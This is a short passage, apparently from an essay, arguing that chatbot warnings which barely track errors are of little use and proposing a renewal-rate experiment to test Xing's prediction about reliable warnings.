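Customers may therefore be right to find such hedges tiresome. A warning that appears on one in nine right answers and only one in four wrong answers is of little use, and people's dislike of it is poor evidence that they would dislike a reliable one. A company could properly test Xing's prediction by giving some of its users a chatbot whose warnings closely tracked its errors, telling them how often those warnings had proved justified, and comparing their renewal rate with that of other users.
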